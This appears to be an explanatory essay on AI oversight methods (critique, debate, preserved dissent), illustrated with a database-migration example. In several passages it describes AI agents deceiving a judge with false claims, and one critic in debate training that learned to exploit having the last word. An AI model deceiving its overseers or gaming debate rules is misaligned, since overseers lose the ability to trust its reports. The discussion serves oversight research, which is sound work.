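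The consultants often agreed on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an "agreement trap". With GPT-4o and Claude, this must have happened in roughly 40% of disputes, given how often the judge accepted their shared answer and was wrong. Each time, one consultant had started with the right answer and given it up. The same false consensus can occur in multi-agent discussion, but here the judge also receives an account of how carefully the two sides resolved their differences. Keeping both first answers in the record would take almost no extra work and would show the reader that there had been a dispute.

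Jiang and colleagues did not train the consultants, and they assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Their method is therefore better suited to finding honest mistakes than to supervising a system that might deliberately mislead its judge.

### Whether to pay for more than one critique

When agents are honest and answers can be checked, there is a strong case for using a single critique. It takes less computation than a full debate and led to practically the same verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Further discussion can also lead agents to drop a good objection, as it did in Adversarial Review.

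Rebuttals could be more useful when one side is trying to win. If the critic invents a fault, the proposer needs a chance to answer, for example by pointing to the line the critic skipped. A dishonest proposer may also defend a false answer with a new false claim, which the critic needs another turn to expose. The debate training experiments gave some support for letting the proposer reply, but one critic learned to exploit having the last word. Extra turns help only if the rules don't let one side make an attack that the other can't answer.

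No experiment has compared one critique with full debate while training both sides to deceive the judge. The test-time results support starting with one critique in ordinary work, but they give little reason to drop rebuttals from a method meant to control dishonest systems.

Preserved dissent has a different advantage, because nobody has to pick the right side before the reader sees the evidence. The gpt-oss judge labeled the faulty program "correct", and that label left out the critic's objection. If a document had kept "try an input of zero", an engineer could have found the error in seconds. Preserving dissent helps most when the objection is specific and a person is willing to investigate it. A long list of speculative objections would waste that person's time.

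In training, however, a developer who must score thousands of answers can't send each dispute to an engineer, so the system has to turn the argument into a label or a number. The developer could still save the objections that the judge rejected and have people examine a sample. If many of them turned out to be right, the judge would be failing the second condition that Elasky and colleagues identified. The same records could supply the past disputes that a system like Minority Sentinel needs before it can overturn a majority.

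### The database migration under each method

With a critic agent, the proposer submits its plan on Wednesday, and the critic objects that nobody has restored the backup. The proposer can't find a record of a restore, so it adds a restore test on Friday and makes the move depend on the result. The manager receives a safer plan and doesn't need to know about the argument. But if the proposer replies that the backup job finishes every night without errors, and the critic gives in, the plan goes to the manager unchanged.

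With preserved dissent, the third agent's objection reaches the manager even if the other two reject it. The outcome then depends on whether the manager checks the objection. A call to the operations team would reveal in a few minutes that nobody has ever tried a restore, but a manager who only counts the votes may approve the move anyway.

In an oversight debate, the engineer might have to judge whether the plan protects the records. The proposer says it does. The critic disagrees, pointing out that the maintenance log shows no restore. The proposer replies that the backup job has never failed. An engineer who opens the log will see that this reply is about making backups, not restoring them, and will rule against the plan. Without checking the log, the engineer may side with whoever sounds more confident. The debate probably adds little if the engineer already knows the backup system as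 well as the critic does.

The verdict "unsafe" would stop the move without showing what would make it safe, so the engineer should attach the critic's objection to it. Disagreement resolution would reveal the missing restore test more directly, but each agent must then keep its answer or adopt the other's. Neither agent can learn from the other's argument whether the backup works, so the dispute should stay open until the operations team has tried to restore the backup.
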